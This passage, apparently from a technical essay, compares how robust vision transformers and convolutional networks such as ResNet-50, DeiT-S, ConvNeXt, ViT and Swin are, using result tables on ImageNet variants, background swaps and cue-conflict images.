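Bai and colleagues removed several of these confounds by comparing ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, which have about 25 and 22 million parameters. They trained both models for 100 epochs on ImageNet alone, and the two reached almost the same accuracy. The table shows their results on three harder sets of images. ImageNet-A has real photographs that are difficult to recognise, ImageNet-C has artificial corruptions, and Stylized-ImageNet removes local texture but keeps the overall shape. The ImageNet-C column gives an error score, so lower is better.

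| Network and training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (error) | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

The best recipe closed about a third of the gap on ImageNet-A and slightly more than half on the other two sets. With 300 epochs of training, DeiT-S also did better on all three sets than ResNet-101, which has twice as many parameters and similar accuracy on ImageNet. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) starts from a similar finding that an improved ResNet, trained with the same recipe as DeiT-S, matched it on ordinary photographs but was clearly less robust.

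Bai and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the transformer's attention-based architecture. But ResNets and vision transformers also differ in other ways, and their own experiment with adversarial examples shows that these differences can matter. After both networks had trained on such examples, ResNet-50 withstood a standard attack on 32.26% of photographs and DeiT-S on 40.32%. Replacing the ResNet's ReLU with a GELU raised its score to 40.27%, so almost all of the difference came from the activation function rather than from attention.

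ConvNeXt allows a stricter comparison because it borrows many design choices from transformers, including the GELU activation, but has no attention. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) compared ConvNeXt with ViT and Swin. All the models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, each with its standard recipe.

To measure reliance on backgrounds, they used photographs whose backgrounds had been replaced with ones from other images, either of the same class or of a random different class. If accuracy drops when the background comes from a different class, the network was relying on the background. They also measured accuracy on cue-conflict images, where a higher score means less reliance on texture.

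| Network | Same-class background | Random background | Drop | Cue-conflict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93.95% | 90.42% | 3.53 | 30.63% |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.35% | 88.00% | 4.34 | 30.78% |
| Swin-B | 90.94% | 86.47% | 4.47 | 26.95% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 95.19% | 91.63% | 3.56 | 35.16% |
| ViT-L/16 | 94.05% | 90.05% | 4.00 | 47.19% |
| Swin-L | 92.99% | 88.47% | 4.52 | 30.08% |

ConvNeXt relied slightly less on backgrounds than the transformers of similar size. This test measures something different from the masking test, because the object stays visible. A network might be able to classify an image from its background alone but rely little on the background when the object is visible. Still, the result does not support the idea that vision transformers in general lose less accuracy than convolutional networks when the background is unhelpful.

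Pinto and colleagues also tested whether transformers draw on several sources of information in an image, as Ghiasi and colleagues suggest. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph of an object, so that either half was enough to tell two classes apart. After fine-tuning the networks on these pairs, they tested them with one half replaced at random. Accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, when they replaced the digit, but stayed above 99% when they replaced the photograph, except for ViT-L/16, which scored 95.66%. Both transformers and convolutional networks had learned the digit, which was easier, and largely ignored the photograph.

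The results for texture are less uniform. ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B score the same on cue-conflict images, but ViT-L/16 scores 12 points higher than ConvNeXt-L. Attention alone can't be the reason, since Swin-L also uses attention and does worse than ConvNeXt-L.

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) compared two base-sized models that were more closely matched. ViT-B/16 (87 million parameters) and ConvNeXt-B (89 million) had the same pretraining dataset and the same ImageNet accuracy, 85.5%. The vision transformer followed shape more often on cue-conflict images. The difference was much smaller between CLIP versions of the two networks, and ConvNeXt was ahead by almost 10 points in the largest CLIP models. The two architectures did about equally well on average across a range of harder versions of ImageNet.

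Vision transformers therefore keep some advantage in following shape when the models are closely matched, but only for certain sizes and kinds of training. They are also more robust in general than a ResNet with the same training, but this advantage mostly disappears against ConvNeXt. Vishniakov and colleagues could not control the number or quality of the images each model saw, so even their comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of architecture.

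None of these studies repeats the object-masking or low-pass tests on matched networks. The two models with 85.5% accuracy would be good candidates for both. One could hide the objects in validation photographs, fill the gaps with several colours as well as blurred content, and see whether the vision transformer still does better. The same models could also classify photographs at several levels of blur. If ConvNeXt did as well as the vision transformer in both tests, attention would be an unlikely explanation for the differences Ghiasi and colleagues found.
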